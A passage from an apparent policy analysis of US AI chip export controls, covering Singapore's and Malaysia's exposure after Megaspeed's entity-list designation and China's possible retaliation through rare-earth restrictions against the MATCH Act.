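Singapore has avoided criticising the rule. Its government said it was reviewing the new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Asked about Megaspeed at a news conference in Canberra on 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government did not want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" around American export controls, according to CNBC, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

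Wong has good reasons to cooperate. Commerce has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export-control system. Singapore also wants American companies to keep running their Asian business from there, and a reputation for smuggling would put that at risk. Singapore can help mainly by sharing records and prosecuting false declarations.

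Malaysia may have more to lose, because Megaspeed put most of its hardware there and the country has been building data centres quickly. EconoTimes reported that shares in Malaysian data-centre companies fell after the rule came out. Operators with American tenants should keep getting chips, but those that relied on Chinese customers may have to replace them.

China objected to the bills well before the scandal. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add them to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Beijing has limited means of punishing Nvidia directly, since the company already expects no revenue from China. Tracking requirements would give Beijing another reason to steer Chinese firms away from American chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security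 risks in the H20.

Beijing could do more harm by restricting supplies of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. It announced tighter controls on them in October 2025, then suspended those controls the next month as part of the trade truce with Washington. If it restored the controls in response to the MATCH Act, the companies that make Nvidia's chips and servers could run short of supplies, regardless of what Nvidia sold in China.
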